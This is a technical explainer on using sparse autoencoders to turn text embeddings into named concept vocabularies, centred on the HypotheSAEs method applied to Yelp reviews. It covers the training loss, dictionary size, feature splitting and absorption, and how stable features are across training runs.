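# Naming sparse autoencoder features of text embeddings to build concept vocabularies

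## From dense text embeddings to a list of named concepts

Naming sparse autoencoder features turns a large collection of texts into a short list of plain-language concepts associated with an outcome, such as a star rating, a click rate or a speaker's party. A model first converts each text into a row of numbers. A small neural network, the sparse autoencoder, then re-expresses each row as a handful of active components, and a language model writes a short description of the components that predict the outcome. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to list candidate concepts beforehand. Its main weakness is that the language model can write a fluent description that misstates what a component responds to.

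Suppose a firm has 200,000 restaurant reviews, rated from one to five stars, and wants to know in words what drives the ratings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called HypotheSAEs to this task, using Yelp reviews. There are too many reviews to read, and the older method of comparing how often words occur in good and bad reviews returns a list of words that someone still has to interpret. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of speeches in the US Congress, which found that the phrase "oil companies" marks Democratic speakers. The phrase alone doesn't show whether the speakers were praising the companies or attacking them.

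"Drives" is a little too strong. The method finds properties of reviews that go with higher or lower ratings, but it doesn't show whether changing the restaurant would change its stars.

### What an embedding holds

A text embedding is a fixed-length vector of numbers that a model computes to represent a whole text. Movva and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers for a review of any length. Texts with related meanings get vectors that lie close together. Ideally, "the soup gave me cramps" ends up nearer to "we were both ill by midnight" than to "the soup was superb", even though the two soup reviews share more words.

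This makes embeddings useful for search and prediction, but it does not make them interpretable. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain why using the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network has far more concepts to encode than it has coordinates, so it spreads each concept over many coordinates, and each coordinate carries part of many concepts. If a regression shows that the 700th coordinate is associated with low ratings, the firm can't describe what it has found, let alone act on it. Single neurons inside language models are no easier to interpret. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

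### Concept vocabularies, and why a list written in advance falls short

The firm instead wants a concept vocabulary, a list of concepts it keeps for explaining or predicting the rating. A concept is a property, stated in words, that a text may or may not have, such as "mentions plans to return to the restaurant". The firm can use this list to build a concept bottleneck, a predictor whose only inputs are a text's values on the named concepts. For reviews, this could be a sheet with twenty yes-or-no columns and one weight per column. Anyone could then trace a predicted two-star rating back to the columns that lowered it.

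Much of the work on concept bottlenecks comes from image classification. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture that its model classifies as a ball pit because "colourful", "spheres" and "fence" score high on it. Early bottlenecks needed a dataset in which people had labelled every concept by hand. Later methods used a language model such as GPT-3 to propose concepts for each class, which removed the hand-labelling but still required a list of concepts written in advance.

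The problem with that order is coverage, the share of the relevant concepts that the vocabulary contains. A bottleneck passes only the listed concepts to the prediction, so the prediction can't use anything the list omits. A restaurant manager would surely list food, service, price and waiting time, but might not list "dissatisfaction with restaurant policies, rules, or restrictions". That is one of the names Movva and colleagues ended up with, and reviews that fit it average 2.37 stars lower than reviews that don't. Nobody knows every concept that matters in real reviews, so researchers can compute coverage only on test data in which they planted the concepts themselves.

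Rao and colleagues raise a different concern about choosing the list of concepts first. The underlying model may be unable to detect a sensible concept, in which case the values in that concept's column of the bottleneck mean little. They therefore find out what the model already distinguishes before naming the concepts.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that simple tools, such as logistic regression or asking a language model directly, are better than sparse autoencoders at detecting a known concept in texts, but much less help to someone who does not yet know which concepts to ask about. The same five people wrote this paper and built HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in the distinction. However, the unfavourable detection results they acknowledge come from large evaluations by other groups, which used autoencoders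 trained on a language model's internal activations, not on embeddings of whole texts.

### One pass through the pipeline

The firm first embeds all 200,000 reviews, then trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors. An SAE is a neural network trained to rebuild its input from a hidden layer in which only a few units are active at once. For Yelp, Movva and colleagues used 1,024 hidden units and allowed at most 32 to be active for any one review. The reasoning is that a whole collection covers many subjects but each review covers only a few. When at most 32 units can be used to rebuild a review's vector, each unit is more useful if it stands for something that recurs across reviews.

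Each hidden unit is a feature. It has a number, called its activation, for every text, and it fires on a text when its activation is above zero or above some stated threshold. The 1,024 features together are the SAE's dictionary. The firm now has a table of activations with 200,000 rows (texts) and 1,024 columns (features), and about 97% of the cells are zero. The firm has not used the star ratings so far.

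They are used in the selection step. A regression predicts the rating from the table, with a penalty that forces most weights to exactly zero. The firm adjusts the penalty until only twenty features have nonzero weights.

The next step is to name each of the twenty features. A language model (GPT-4o in the original experiments) reads ten reviews on which the feature fires strongly and ten on which it barely fires, then writes down a concept that the first ten share and the second ten lack. Movva and colleagues repeated this three times per feature and kept the concept that best matched where the feature fires. That concept becomes the feature's name, which other papers call a label, an explanation or an interpretation.

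The last step checks the names without using the SAE. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads 10,000 reviews not used in the earlier steps and judges, yes or no, whether each review has each named property. These judgements are called annotations. If the yes answers for a name go with higher or lower ratings, the firm has support for a hypothesis, which is a named concept together with the claim that it goes with a higher or lower outcome. Finding the hypotheses cost about a dollar and took about twenty minutes, because a language model reads texts only for the twenty surviving features instead of reading all 200,000 training reviews.

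One of the resulting names was "mentions food poisoning or symptoms of foodborne illness". Held-out reviews that fit it average 2.32 stars below the rest, but the name alone accounts for only 2% of the variation in ratings because few reviews fit it. On a five-point scale, these two figures imply that at most about 2% of the held-out reviews do. The same run also produced a broader name, "mentions issues related to food safety, hygiene, or improper food handling", which has a somewhat smaller gap (1.98 stars) but accounts for much more of the variation (15%).

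A manager would probably have listed food poisoning without help. It is a useful example mainly because the meaning of its name is clear.

### Feature, concept and name

In the food-poisoning example, the feature is a column of numbers recording how strongly one hidden unit responds to each review. The concept is a property of reviews, that the writer reports falling ill from the food. The name is the eight words that GPT-4o produced after reading twenty reviews. Peng and colleagues reserve the term "interpretable feature" for a feature whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Naming a feature does not show that it meets this definition, so each feature has to be checked.

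A published number may describe either a feature or its name. The gap of 2.32 stars describes the name. Movva and colleagues calculated it by asking GPT-4o-mini which held-out reviews mention food poisoning, without using the feature's activations. The regression that picked this feature out of 1,024 used only activations, not the name, so its result supports the hypothesis only to the extent that the name describes the feature accurately.

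Movva warns in *HypotheSAEs*, the guide to the method's public code, that the language model's description will sometimes fail to summarise what activates the feature. One reason is that the model sees so few texts. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, showing GPT-4o only the strongest tenth of a feature's firings produced names that were too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that fires on European leaders. Chance also matters, because each attempt draws a different sample of reviews and the model's wording varies from run to run. For one Yelp feature, Movva and colleagues got both "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" and a vague description of management responding to a complaint. The billing name predicted ratings on new reviews, but the vague one hardly did.

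A feature may also not correspond to any concept. Rao and colleagues note that sparsity does not guarantee interpretable features. Even when a feature is well named, the name treats the concept as either present or absent, while the activation varies in strength. Because the limit of 32 active features is the same for short and long reviews, a two-line review can activate features that are only faintly related to it.

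The annotator, GPT-4o-mini, may also mislabel reviews. Its labels for the name about restaurant policies alone explain 53% of the variation in Yelp stars. Complaints about house rules would have to be remarkably common for those labels to be accurate. It seems more likely that GPT-4o-mini marks many reviews as matches when they are simply angry, in which case the column in the firm's sheet measures something broader than its heading.

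### Where the method came from

*An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* dates sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to 1997. In the early 2010s, Makhzani and Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero (k is 32 in the Yelp example). Researchers at the time trained SAEs on images and got features for things like edges. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Bricken and colleagues, trained SAEs on the internal activations of language models to find out what the models represent. Some of the resulting features fired on recognisable things such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

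O'Neill and colleagues moved from single words in context to whole documents. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, had GPT-4o label each feature, and had GPT-4o-mini predict from the label alone whether the feature would fire on unseen abstracts. They call this the first application of SAEs to dense text embeddings in their introduction, but "one of the first" in their abstract. Their goal was to improve literature search by letting users turn features up or down to change the results, so they had no outcome to predict.

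Discover-then-Name used SAE features to build a concept bottleneck for images. Rao and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one shared vector space. They trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for a large set of web images, without using the captions. Each SAE feature has a direction in the shared space, and they named it with the closest of the 20,000 most frequent English words. They then froze the SAE and fitted linear classifiers on top of it for four image datasets, reusing the same named features each time. Human raters found the images that most strongly activated an SAE feature more consistent as a group than those for a raw CLIP coordinate. Features whose direction lay far from any word did poorly, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that some of them match no consistent human concept.

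Single words can name concepts like "turquoise" or "asleep", but they would not adequately describe "mentions plans to return to the restaurant", which is one reason to have a language model write the names when the data are texts. The classifiers in Discover-then-Name run on the feature activations, and the names only label those features, so a bad name doesn't affect accuracy and misleads only the person reading the explanation. HypotheSAEs, by contrast, discards the activations before the final check and keeps the names, so a bad name usually reduces predictive power, which gives users a chance to notice it.

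In 2025, HypotheSAEs combined these pieces for texts paired with an outcome. It embeds whole texts, selects the SAE features that predict the outcome, gives them free-form names, and tests them using the names alone. Later work has applied SAEs to text collections without a single outcome. For example, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses them to compare datasets, find correlations, and cluster and retrieve texts, with a particular focus on text written by language models.

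The methods it is compared with in later tests use the same reviews and star ratings. Topic clustering, for which BERTopic is the standard tool, groups texts with similar embeddings and has a language model label each group. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it directly for hypotheses, then asks for new ones when the current ones give the wrong prediction for a text. NLParam falls somewhere between these approaches and SAEs. It trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from embeddings, then has a language model propose descriptions of the network's few hidden units.

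## Training a sparse dictionary on text

Every later step of HypotheSAEs uses the SAE's features. If no feature responds to complaints about parking, the regression can't select one and GPT-4o can't name it. The dictionary, which is fixed before naming begins, therefore limits what the method can find.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Movva and colleagues use Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder. Let x be the embedding of one text, a column of 1,536 numbers. The SAE has an encoder matrix E with one row for each feature and a decoder matrix D with one column for each feature. If the dictionary has M features, E has M rows and D has M columns, each 1,536 numbers long. Two vectors of constants, b and c, complete the network, which computes

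    z = ReLU(TopK(E(x − b) + c))
    x̂ = Dz + b

The vector b starts out as the geometric median of the training embeddings, which is roughly the embedding of a typical text. Subtracting b from a text's embedding means the features only need to account for how the text differs from the typical one. Multiplying the difference by E and adding c gives every feature a score. TopK keeps only the k highest scores, and ReLU sets any negative score among them to zero. The result, z, lists the text's M activations. To rebuild the embedding, the decoder multiplies the column of each active feature by its activation, sums the results, and adds b back.

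Training looks for values of E, D, b and c that make the reconstruction loss small across the whole collection:

    L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the 1,536 numbers in the original embedding and their rebuilt values. It does not involve words or concepts. Movva and colleagues keep every decoder column at length one, so an activation directly measures how much its feature contributes to the rebuilt embedding.

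Many SAEs encourage sparsity with a penalty on the size of the activations instead of a fixed k. O'Neill and colleagues avoided the penalty because it makes activations systematically too small.

### A worked example with four features

Suppose embeddings had only three coordinates, which stood for food, service and price. The coordinates of real embeddings have no such meanings. The dictionary has four features, k is 2, and b is zero. Three features match the coordinates. The fourth, "refund", responds to disputes over the bill, so its direction lies between service and price.

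A customer writes in a review that the waiter refused to correct the bill and that the soup was cold. The review's embedding is (0.5, 0.6, 0.8), which is exactly 1.0 times the refund direction plus 0.5 times the food direction. Early in training, each encoder row is still a copy of its decoder column, as Movva and colleagues initialize it, except that the row for food has shrunk to (0.4, 0, 0).

| Feature | Decoder column | Score early in training | Score after training |
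|---|---|---|---|
| food | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5, kept |
| service | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| price | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8, kept | 0 |
| refund | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.0, kept | 1.0, kept |

With the early scores, TopK keeps refund and price. The decoder returns 1.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 0.6, 1.6), and the loss is 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89. The rebuilt review includes the price twice and leaves out the soup.

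Training removes the double count by changing the encoder rows. If the row for price becomes (0, −1.33, 1), the feature still scores 1 on a review purely about price but 0 on a quarrel over the bill. The row for service can change in the same way, to (0, 1, −0.75), and refund can take the row (0, 3, 4) with a constant of −4. Once food has its full weight again, only refund and food fire, the decoder returns (0.5, 0.6, 0.8), and the loss is zero. This is why the encoder and decoder have separate weights. O'Neill and colleagues explain that a decoder column gives what a feature adds to the embedding, while training adjusts the encoder row to compute the right amount of each feature when features overlap.

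### Reviving features that never fire

The food feature can also fail to learn early in training. Because TopK set its score to zero, its weights had no effect on the rebuilt review, so the reconstruction loss provides no gradient for updating them. If this happens on every review, the feature never changes or fires, and is called dead.

Movva and colleagues count a feature as dead after 256 training steps in a row without selection. At 512 texts a step, that is about 131,000 texts. They then add an auxiliary loss, which fits the dead features to whatever the live ones failed to rebuild:

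    L_aux = ‖Dz_dead − (x − x̂)‖²
    total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + L_aux / 32

Here z_dead holds the activations of the highest-scoring dead features, up to 2k of them, and zeros everywhere else. In the example, the live features leave an error of (0.5, 0, −0.8). If food is dead, its score of 0.2 gives an auxiliary loss of 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.73, which adds about 0.02 to the total loss. Raising the encoder weight for food reduces the auxiliary loss, so training raises its score until it reaches the top two. The weight of 1/32 keeps the auxiliary loss from disturbing the live features much.

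Movva and colleagues train for up to 200 passes over the data and stop once the loss on validation texts has not improved for five passes.

### Dictionary size and active features per text

The resulting features depend mostly on the dictionary size M and the limit k on active features per text. Movva and colleagues give a hypothetical example using restaurant reviews. With M = 16 and k = 4, a single feature might fire whenever a review mentions price. With M = 32 and the same k, there might be one feature for high prices and another for low ones, an effect called feature splitting. If k also rises to 8, the SAE might also encode minor properties, such as the number of exclamation marks. Raising M or k gives finer features, but also more that duplicate each other or make no sense to a reader.

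The ratio of the two settings shows how broad the features can be. Each text activates at most k of the M features, so the average feature fires on at most k/M of the texts. The values Movva and colleagues chose for their collections differ widely on this measure:

| Collection | Training texts | M and k | Largest possible average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 5 target topics | about 8,000 articles | 32 and 4 | 12.5% |
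| Wikipedia, 15 target topics | about 8,000 articles | 64 and 4 | 6.3% |
| Bills in the US Congress | about 17,000 bills | 64 and 4 | 6.3% |
| Upworthy headlines | about 14,000 headlines | 256 and 8, plus 32 and 4 | 3.1% and 12.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 200,000 reviews | 1,024 and 32 | 3.1% |
| Speeches in the US Congress | 114,000 excerpts | 4,096 and 32 | 0.8% |

The number of texts explains only part of the difference in dictionary size. Movva and colleagues had fewer speech excerpts than reviews but chose a dictionary four times as large for the excerpts, perhaps because congressional speeches cover more subjects than restaurant reviews. In the guide to the code, Movva recommends starting with M = 64 and k = 4 for about 1,000 texts, M = 256 and k = 8 for about 10,000, and M = 1,024 and k = 8 for about 100,000. The guide bases M on the size of the collection and k on the length and complexity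 of individual texts.

A single dictionary may also be too fine for some concepts. A firm may want both "mentions prices" and "mentions that the cocktails were cheap during happy hour", but a large SAE may only have a feature for the cocktails. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues trained one SAE with 256 features and another with 32, combined their activations into one table of 288 columns, and used the regression to select among them. This improved predictions on the validation set. The code also offers a Matryoshka SAE, which trains one dictionary to rebuild each text several times, for instance from its first 64 features, its first 256, and all 1,024. The early features have to work without the later ones, which should keep them general. Movva cautions that the team hasn't tested this option thoroughly.

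Another option, Batch Top-K, lets the number of features vary between texts. During training it keeps the k × B highest activations across a batch of B texts, so a two-line review can use fewer features than a long one.

### The outcome helps to choose the dictionary

Each SAE is trained without supervision, since its loss does not contain the star ratings, but Movva and colleagues use the ratings to choose among SAEs. For every combination of M and k that they try, they train an SAE and fit the sparse regression that will later select the features. They keep the combination that best predicts the ratings on validation texts. The ratings therefore help to decide how fine the vocabulary is.

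The two Wikipedia tasks show the effect. Both use the same 11,979 articles and embeddings. The outcome is whether an article belongs to any of the five most common topics in one task, and any of the fifteen most common in the other. The best dictionary had 32 features for five topics and 64 for fifteen. Apart from chance differences between training runs, only the outcome and the number of hypotheses differed.

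This tuning doesn't inflate the final test results, because Movva and colleagues test the hypotheses on texts not used for tuning. But a dictionary tuned on star ratings may not suit another outcome, such as whether a customer comes back. Someone who wants a vocabulary that doesn't depend on the outcome can set M and k using Movva and colleagues' rules of thumb instead.

Movva and colleagues also measured how much predictive information the SAE itself loses by predicting each outcome from the raw embeddings and then from all the SAE activations. The loss was small for Yelp and the speeches, but AUC fell by 0.08 for the headlines. (AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) A larger SAE did not help, and they suspect that 14,000 headlines were too few to train one.

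### What a larger dictionary buys

O'Neill and colleagues had studied the effect of M and k on reconstruction in 2024, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features for abstracts in astrophysics and machine learning. They measured the share of the variation in the embeddings that the SAE failed to rebuild. For a fixed k, this error followed a power law in the size of the dictionary:

    error = a × M^(−α), with α between 0.12 and 0.18

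An exponent this small means that doubling the dictionary size removes only 8% to 12% of the remaining error. On the astrophysics abstracts with k = 16, going from 3,072 to 12,288 features lowered the error from 22.6% to 19.6%. Raising k from 16 to 128 with 3,072 features had a much larger effect, halving the error to 11.1%. The error also fell as a power of the training computation, and each doubling of computation removed roughly 7% to 10% of the remaining error.

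These laws describe reconstruction, which is not the main concern when naming features. In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini used feature labels to predict where the features fire, and its predictions were more accurate when M and k were smaller. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to coarser features, which are easier to describe. Most of the dictionaries in HypotheSAEs are also much smaller than any that O'Neill and colleagues trained, so the exponents may not hold there.

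The power law also held for another embedding model and another kind of text. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, using E5-large-v2, an open model that produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They kept k at 32 and tried dictionaries of 4,096, 8,192 and 12,288 features, which rebuilt 91.4%, 92.1% and 92.6% of the variation. The unexplained share fell from 8.6% to 7.4% when the dictionary tripled, which gives an exponent of 0.14. O'Neill and colleagues had found 0.13 and 0.14 for k = 32.

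The error was about half what O'Neill and colleagues got with the same M and k. A sentence probably contains less to reconstruct than an abstract, though the two teams also used different embedding models.

Shin and Kim argue that their features are distinct because the decoder columns have an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. This is weak evidence. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions average about 0.025, so the learned columns overlap slightly more than random ones. The average over all pairs could also be low even if there were many small groups of near-duplicates.

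### Taking features from a language model instead

All the SAEs so far read one vector per text, and their developers trained them on the collection they wanted to analyse. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a toolkit for analysing collections of texts that uses a large SAE already trained on a language model's internal activations. The company Goodfire trained this SAE, which has 65,536 features, on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, using chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. About 61,500 of the features already had descriptions, which Jiang and colleagues reused, writing new ones in some cases.

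A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has an internal vector for each one. The SAE gives a separate list of activations for every token. To get one vector for a document, Jiang and colleagues take each feature's maximum over all the tokens. For some analyses they then record only whether each feature was active. Because of the maximum, one line about valet parking at the end of a long review would give a parking feature about as high a value as a whole review about parking. The text can come from any source because the language model only reads it.

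Retrieval models, which search engines use to match queries with documents, also produce a vector for each token before combining the vectors. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained SAEs on the token vectors of three such models without changing the models. They then treated each feature as a word and ranked documents with BM25, a standard keyword search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

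| | Movva and colleagues, Yelp | Jiang and colleagues | Clavié and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the text | text-embedding-3-small | Llama 3.3 70B | three retrieval models |
| Input to the SAE | one vector per text | one vector per token | one vector per token |
| Texts used to train the SAE | the reviews themselves | chatbot conversations | educational web pages |
| Features | 1,024 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
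| Step from tokens to document | none | maximum | sum |

Training an SAE on the collection itself takes little compute. The simplest version of HypotheSAEs took 7.9 minutes on the congressional speeches, including naming the features, so training the SAE on one workstation graphics card took less than that. Movva says that a laptop is enough, although one with 8 GB of memory begins to run out at around 500,000 embeddings. The collection does need to contain enough texts of the right kind, and a firm with 300 reviews can't train a useful dictionary on them.

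The firm could run those 300 reviews through a pretrained SAE, which needs no further training, but a 70-billion-parameter model would still have to process every document. Jiang and colleagues did this through Goodfire's online service, which accepts at most 2,048 tokens at a time. They only have to process each document once, since they can reuse the vectors in later comparisons. Clavié and colleagues trained their own token-level SAEs and report that each run took under two hours on a single A100 graphics card. Their settings also list three passes over 30 billion tokens, which one A100 couldn't process in that time, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

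A dictionary trained on the collection being studied, such as restaurant reviews, can use all 1,024 of its features to distinguish between restaurants. One trained on chatbot conversations covers far more subjects, but may have few features that distinguish a slow kitchen from a rude waiter. But because it was trained on other text, it can contain features for things that are rare in the collection. Jiang and colleagues could detect a pattern planted in ten texts out of a thousand. Movva's rule of thumb is to train 64 features on a thousand texts, and few of those would represent something that occurs in 1% of the texts.

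Details may also disappear when a model combines its token vectors into a single one. The best evidence comes from LIMIT, a search benchmark built to expose the weaknesses of single-vector retrieval. The retrieval model Contriever placed under 3% of the relevant documents among its first twenty results when it used single vectors, while Clavié and colleagues got 51% with SAE features from the same model's tokens. They attribute the gap to the way single-vector models score documents, so some of the missing detail may still be in the vector. On a broader set of search tasks, the gap was much smaller for Contriever and almost vanished for Nomic, a stronger model. The whole-text embedding seems to be enough for predicting star ratings, since the Yelp SAE kept nearly all of the embedding's predictive power.

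An SAE can't add information that the underlying model didn't encode. When Clavié and colleagues applied the same procedure to BERT, a general language model without retrieval training, search quality was about half what it was with the retrieval models.

It is not clear which approach finds better hypotheses about an outcome. Jiang and colleagues compare their toolkit mainly with language models and dense embeddings, and their tasks differ from those of HypotheSAEs.

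Clavié and colleagues found that summing a feature's activations over the tokens gave slightly but consistently better search results than taking the maximum. They think this is because a sum reflects how often a feature recurs, while the maximum keeps only its strongest activation. A sum also grows with document length, which BM25 corrects for but a plain regression would not.

### How often features fire

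The ratio k/M limits the average firing rate, but a typical feature's rate can be far from the average. Clavié and colleagues counted how many documents each of their features appeared in across MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. The counts roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common word in a language occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. The main exception was a group of features that fired on a very large share of the documents, much as "the" and "of" occur in almost every English text.

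Clavié and colleagues deleted these very frequent features to test whether they were useful. Removing the most frequent 1% (327 features) lowered search quality by 1%, and removing the top 10% lowered it by 8.3%. So the few hundred most frequent features were of little use for telling documents apart, but the next few thousand were useful.

They also had Gemini 3 Pro sort the features by what they respond to. More than half responded to a broad topic such as archaeology, a third to a particular word such as "bridge", and about a tenth to one narrow idea in different wordings, such as buying and purchasing. The researchers checked 500 of these judgements by hand and agreed with every one, but because they were reviewing Gemini's answers, they were more likely to agree than if they had sorted the features themselves. The features that respond to one word are the least useful for building a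 concept vocabulary, because counting words would find them too.

The opposite problem, features that hardly ever fire, is more serious for naming. In Shin and Kim's largest dictionary, the average feature can fire on at most 0.26% of the 3.8 million sentences, or about 10,000. The median feature fired on fewer than 40, or about one in 100,000. Shin and Kim take this as a sign that the features capture specific, rare contexts rather than noise. But a feature that responds to a few unrelated sentences would also fire rarely, so a low firing rate doesn't show which is the case.

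Their count of dead features is also unclear. They describe the dictionary as having "zero dead neurons" but then give a rate of 0.74%, which would be about 90 of the 12,288 features. O'Neill and colleagues also report that every feature was alive at the end of training, but one of their figures is hard to reconcile with that. For the astrophysics SAE with M = 12,288 and k = 16, the average logarithm of the firing rate is −6.27. A feature that fired on just one of the 272,000 abstracts would have a value of −5.43. The average could only be lower than that if some features never fired and the calculation replaced zero with a tiny number.

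Rare features are a problem for the firm with 200,000 reviews. A feature that fires once in 100,000 texts would fire on about two of them, but GPT-4o needs ten strongly activating examples to write a name. The feature would most likely not fire on any of the 10,000 held-out reviews, so the firm could not test it. In the Yelp dictionary, the average feature can fire on up to 6,250 of the training reviews.

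## Whether learned features are single, repeatable concepts

A feature can fire on thousands of reviews and still have no accurate name if it doesn't represent a single concept. Splitting spreads one concept over several narrower features, as with the separate features for high and low prices. In absorption, a general feature may fail to fire on texts that fit it because a more specific feature fires instead. A single feature may also fire on unrelated texts. Even if every feature in a dictionary represents one concept, a second training run may produce a different set of features.

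### Splitting and absorption

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains feature splitting using a collection in which some texts are about pet dogs and others about pet cats. If the SAE has one feature available for these texts, that feature fires on all of them, and "mentions a pet" would be a good name for it. If it has two, the best reconstruction comes from one feature for pet dogs and one for pet cats, and no feature fires on pets in general. The dictionary needs three features to represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The limit on active features also favors combined features, since "pet" and "dog" use two of the k features that can be active on a text, while "pet dog" uses one.

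In the restaurant reviews, complaints about high prices might be split among features for the high cost of wine, brunches and parking. Each feature would fire on few reviews and explain little of the variation in star ratings, so the regression might keep several of these near-duplicates or none of them. The vocabulary could then lack price as a concept even though many customers care about it.

Absorption is harder to spot because the general feature still exists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not fire on "lion" because another feature already responds to that word.

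Peng and colleagues measured the same effect in text embeddings. They trained SAEs of many sizes on embeddings of 90 million texts from Google's gemini-embedding-2. In each dictionary they looked for the feature that best detects inputs beginning with "a", and then checked how often it fires on inputs with particular opening letters:

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
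| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 features, the general "a" feature does not fire on most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", and three narrower features fire instead. Each narrower feature's decoder column contains part of the "a" direction, so when it fires it also reconstructs the general concept, and the "a" feature has little to add.

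A feature for complaints about price could likewise fail to activate on reviews about overpriced wine. GPT-4o might still name it "complains about high prices", and the annotation step, which uses only the name, would then count the wine reviews as well. But the regression runs before annotation and uses the feature's activations, which are zero for the wine reviews. It would therefore underestimate how much price explains and may drop the feature, leaving a gap in the vocabulary.

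The general "a" feature returns in the largest dictionary. The dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised k for the smaller dictionaries from 32 to 128, the value used for the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from setting k too low. If so, the settings of k = 4 and k = 8 that HypotheSAEs uses for small collections may also cause splitting, although a dictionary of 64 features has little room for narrow concepts anyway.

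### Mixed features

In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that fires on a list of mathematical transforms, a description of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, an explanation of electrical transformers, and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. Their dictionary of 131,072 features has separate features for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, sequences of geometric transformations, and change in general. A small SAE can save space by merging concepts that tend to occur together, and here a shared word seems to have been enough for the SAE to merge them.

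A language model would probably name the small dictionary's feature "mentions transformation", which describes most of the examples but not the Autobots. If such a feature predicted an outcome, its activations would not show which of the concepts it combines was responsible. The vocabulary entry would cover only part of what the regression selected, and the other concepts would be missing from the vocabulary.

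O'Neill and colleagues also compared their astrophysics dictionary with their machine-learning dictionary and found ten pairs of well-described features with almost identical decoder directions (cosine similarity above 0.95) but little common meaning. The features in each pair also fired in similar patterns, with an average similarity of 0.91. In one pair, "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" matched "Subgraphs and their representations". It seems likely that both features respond to something in the wording, perhaps "sub" itself, and that their names differ because the two collections cover different subjects.

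### Feature families in embedding dictionaries

Splitting compares dictionaries of different sizes. O'Neill and colleagues also looked for related features within one dictionary, which they call feature families: a general "parent" that fires often, with several more specific "children". They considered only features whose labels predicted firing well. For each pair of features i and j they counted the abstracts on which both fire and divided by how often feature i fires:

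    overlap = (abstracts on which i and j both fire) / (abstracts on which i fires)

They ignored overlaps below 0.1, joined the strongest remaining links into a tree, and pointed each link from the feature that fires more often to the less frequent one. A family is a top feature and all the features below it. To find smaller families inside the larger ones, they removed the parents and repeated the procedure, for three rounds in total.

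The typical family had five to seven members. One family in the astrophysics dictionary covers machine learning, with features for neural networks, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis. In astrophysics, parent features fired together with their child features about 7 to 12 times as often as the child features fired with each other, as expected in a real hierarchy. In the machine-learning abstracts, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Depending on the dictionary, 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that GPT-4o could describe well as a whole.

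Feature families create duplicates in a concept vocabulary. The two Yelp names about food poisoning and food safety look like a child and its parent, and a regression that keeps both puts overlapping columns in the firm's sheet. Knowing the families would let the firm choose how general its concepts should be. However, the method can't reveal absorption, because it relies on features firing together and an absorbed parent doesn't fire when its child does.

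Tracing how features split between a small dictionary and a larger one is also error-prone. O'Neill and colleagues matched each feature in the larger dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the smaller one. This matched a feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star, with two new features, one for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, which belong to cosmology, and one for Lyman-break galaxies. They suspect that the only link is the similar abbreviations LBV, LTB and LBG. The matching therefore made two new concepts look like a split in an old one.

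Other features recurred across dictionary sizes. With k = 16, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 features in the smallest dictionary had a near-identical counterpart in both larger ones, which had 6,144 and 9,216 features. This number fell sharply as k increased.

### Two training runs on the same texts

The firm's twenty names come from a single training run, which begins with random weights. Paulo and Belrose tested how much this matters for SAEs trained on the internal activations of language models. They trained two SAEs of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a small model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner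 and both similarities are at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For SAEs of 131,072 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

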